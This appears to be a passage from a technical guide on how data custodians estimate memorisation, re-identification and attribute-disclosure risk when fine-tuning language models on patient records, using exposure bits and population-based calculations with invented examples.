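Every rank so far comes from a single way of writing the row. Since the encoding format changes how much a model appears to have memorised, a custodian should score the same row in several formats and column orders. Here are invented results for row 8:

| How the custodian writes row 8 | Rank of epilepsy among 16 | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Key-value pairs | 1 | 4.0 bits |
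| Comma-separated values, age first | 2 | 3.0 bits |
| Sentences | 3 | 2.4 bits |
| Comma-separated values, area first | 4 | 2.0 bits |
| JSON | 6 | 1.4 bits |

The worst-case exposure is 4 bits and the average is 2.6. A report that gave only the JSON result would make the row look little different from a lucky guess. Averaging the ranks before converting to bits gives a mean rank of 3.2, or 2.3 bits, so the custodian must say which average it used.

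The worst case is appropriate for a public model, because an intruder can try every format. But it exaggerates the risk, because an intruder who sees five different rankings doesn't know which one is right. Even if a model had memorised nothing and each format ranked the diagnoses in an independent random order, the true diagnosis would come first in at least one of the five about 28% of the time. The custodian should therefore calculate the same worst case for the model trained without the row and report the difference.

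A single ranking by average log-probability across formats is closer to what a careful intruder would use. Capano and Böhler similarly average over 48 variations. The custodian should fix the list of formats before seeing any results, whichever rule it prefers.

If the diagnosis is not the last column, the custodian has to insert each candidate diagnosis into the row and compare the probabilities of the complete strings. The custodian can test all 24 possible orders of four columns, but ten columns have more than 3.6 million, so the custodian would have to test a random sample. Long names such as "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease" may also get lower probabilities because they contain more tokens than "asthma". Comparing the result with the model trained without the row largely removes this effect.

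Carlini and colleagues reported that the exact wording around a secret did not matter much, but their secrets were random numbers and their models were much smaller, so this is weak evidence about tables. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that exposure depends heavily on whether the training text lets the model read the answer in its input. In their banking experiment, the model always had to write the customer's code in its reply. When the request also contained the code, the model learned to copy it, and the median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 appearances. When the request did not contain the code, the median reached the maximum by 16 appearances.

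A model that learns to predict a diagnosis from age, sex and area has to produce something that is not in its input, as in the experiment with hidden codes, whereas a model that rewrites a record the user has pasted in can copy. The custodian also has to leave the diagnosis out of the prompt when testing. Schwarzschild and colleagues' copying model repeated whatever code the request contained, including codes it had never seen, so a test that left the code in would have measured copying instead of memory.

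### From a revealed row to a person

Exposure, differential privacy and conformal sets all concern what an intruder can get from the model. To learn who a revealed row belongs to, the intruder also needs the population. The two parts combine as follows:

chance of identification through the model = chance that the model reveals the attributes × chance that those attributes point to the right person

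Suppose the hospital table also lists occupations, and the man in row 8 is one of four retired teachers among the forty 82-year-old men in N2. If an intruder has a 0.2 chance of getting the model to write this man's attributes within a stated number of attempts, and then picks one of the four teachers at random, the chance of identifying him is 0.2 × 1/4, or 0.05. Without the occupation column, it would be 0.2 × 1/40, or 0.005. For a model that is not public, a custodian who follows Ontario's method would multiply the result by the probability that somebody attacks.

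*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for tools that remove identifying details from text, provides a way to calculate the second factor. Krčo and colleagues took real combinations of attributes from US census survey data, had a language model write texts that mention them, and ran the texts through the tools. The same language model then tried to infer the attributes from what was left. If the model recovers a direct identifier such as a phone number, the benchmark sets the risk to 1. Otherwise, it uses Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye's population model to estimate the chance that the correctly inferred attributes single out the right person in the United States.

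A risk above 0.2, which corresponds to a k of 5, counts as re-identification. By this standard, the tools left an average of 57% of people re-identifiable when the texts stated their attributes explicitly, compared with 99% without a tool. Krčo and colleagues chose people whose attributes identified them with a probability above 90%, so these rates do not describe the general public.

For a fine-tuned model, the custodian would replace the cleaned text with the model's output and keep the rest of the calculation. This improves on class size because it counts only the attributes the model reveals. Suppose the model reveals all four of the man's attributes with probability 0.2, and only his age, sex and area with probability 0.3. The total is 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.3 × 1/40, or 0.0575.

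Population data are not always available, especially for details in doctors' notes. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to estimate how many people in the world match everything a text reveals about its author. The method, BRANCH, breaks the question into smaller ones, such as how many people live in a town and what share of them work in technology, and accounts for attributes that tend to occur together. Its estimate was within a factor of five of the reference value for 73% of texts. That is impressive for such a hard question, but a fivefold error could still make a risk of 1/4 look like 1/20.

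Zheng and colleagues also express the number of matching people in bits, as log₂ k, so forty men correspond to 5.3 bits. The 3 bits of exposure in row 8 narrow down the man's diagnosis, not the group of forty men who share his age, sex and area, so subtracting them from the 5.3 bits would be a mistake.

### When multiplying goes wrong

The product is correct for one person if the second factor is the chance of picking that person once the model has revealed the attributes. It can be badly wrong if a custodian multiplies averages over a whole table, as this invented table of 100 patients shows:

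| Patients | Chance that the model reveals the row | Chance that the row points to the right person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with rare attributes | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90 with common attributes | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| **Average** | **0.059** | **0.118** |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.7%. Multiplying for each patient first and then averaging gives 5.0%, about seven times as much, because the patients whose rows the model reveals most readily are also the easiest to identify. Multiplying the averages can also give too high a figure. In one of Kouam and colleagues' datasets, the model memorised people with regular routines more than people with varied ones, so a custodian cannot assume that unusual people are always the most exposed. The custodian should calculate the product for each patient and report the highest values as well as the average.

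Both factors must also refer to the same intruder. If the intruder knows that the man is a patient, the relevant count is the number of matches in the table, not in the population. An intruder who types in the man's age, sex and area did not learn them from the model, so they cannot count as revealed.

That last case is the most important harm the product omits. A neighbour already knows who the man is and wants his diagnosis. The neighbour enters "82,M,N2,", and the fine-tuned model gives "epilepsy" a probability of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the model trained without his row. The neighbour learns nobody's identity from the model, so the product is zero, but fine-tuning on the man's row has made a correct answer more likely. Measuring this harm requires a separate measure of attribute disclosure. On Giomi and colleagues' scale, the increase is (0.20 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08), or 0.13.

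The product also leaves out confidential values that a whole group shares, such as the hepatitis of the two 51-year-old men in N1, and illnesses that membership alone reveals. It counts only correct identifications, so it excludes the harm done when the model writes "82,M,N2,diabetes" and somebody believes it.
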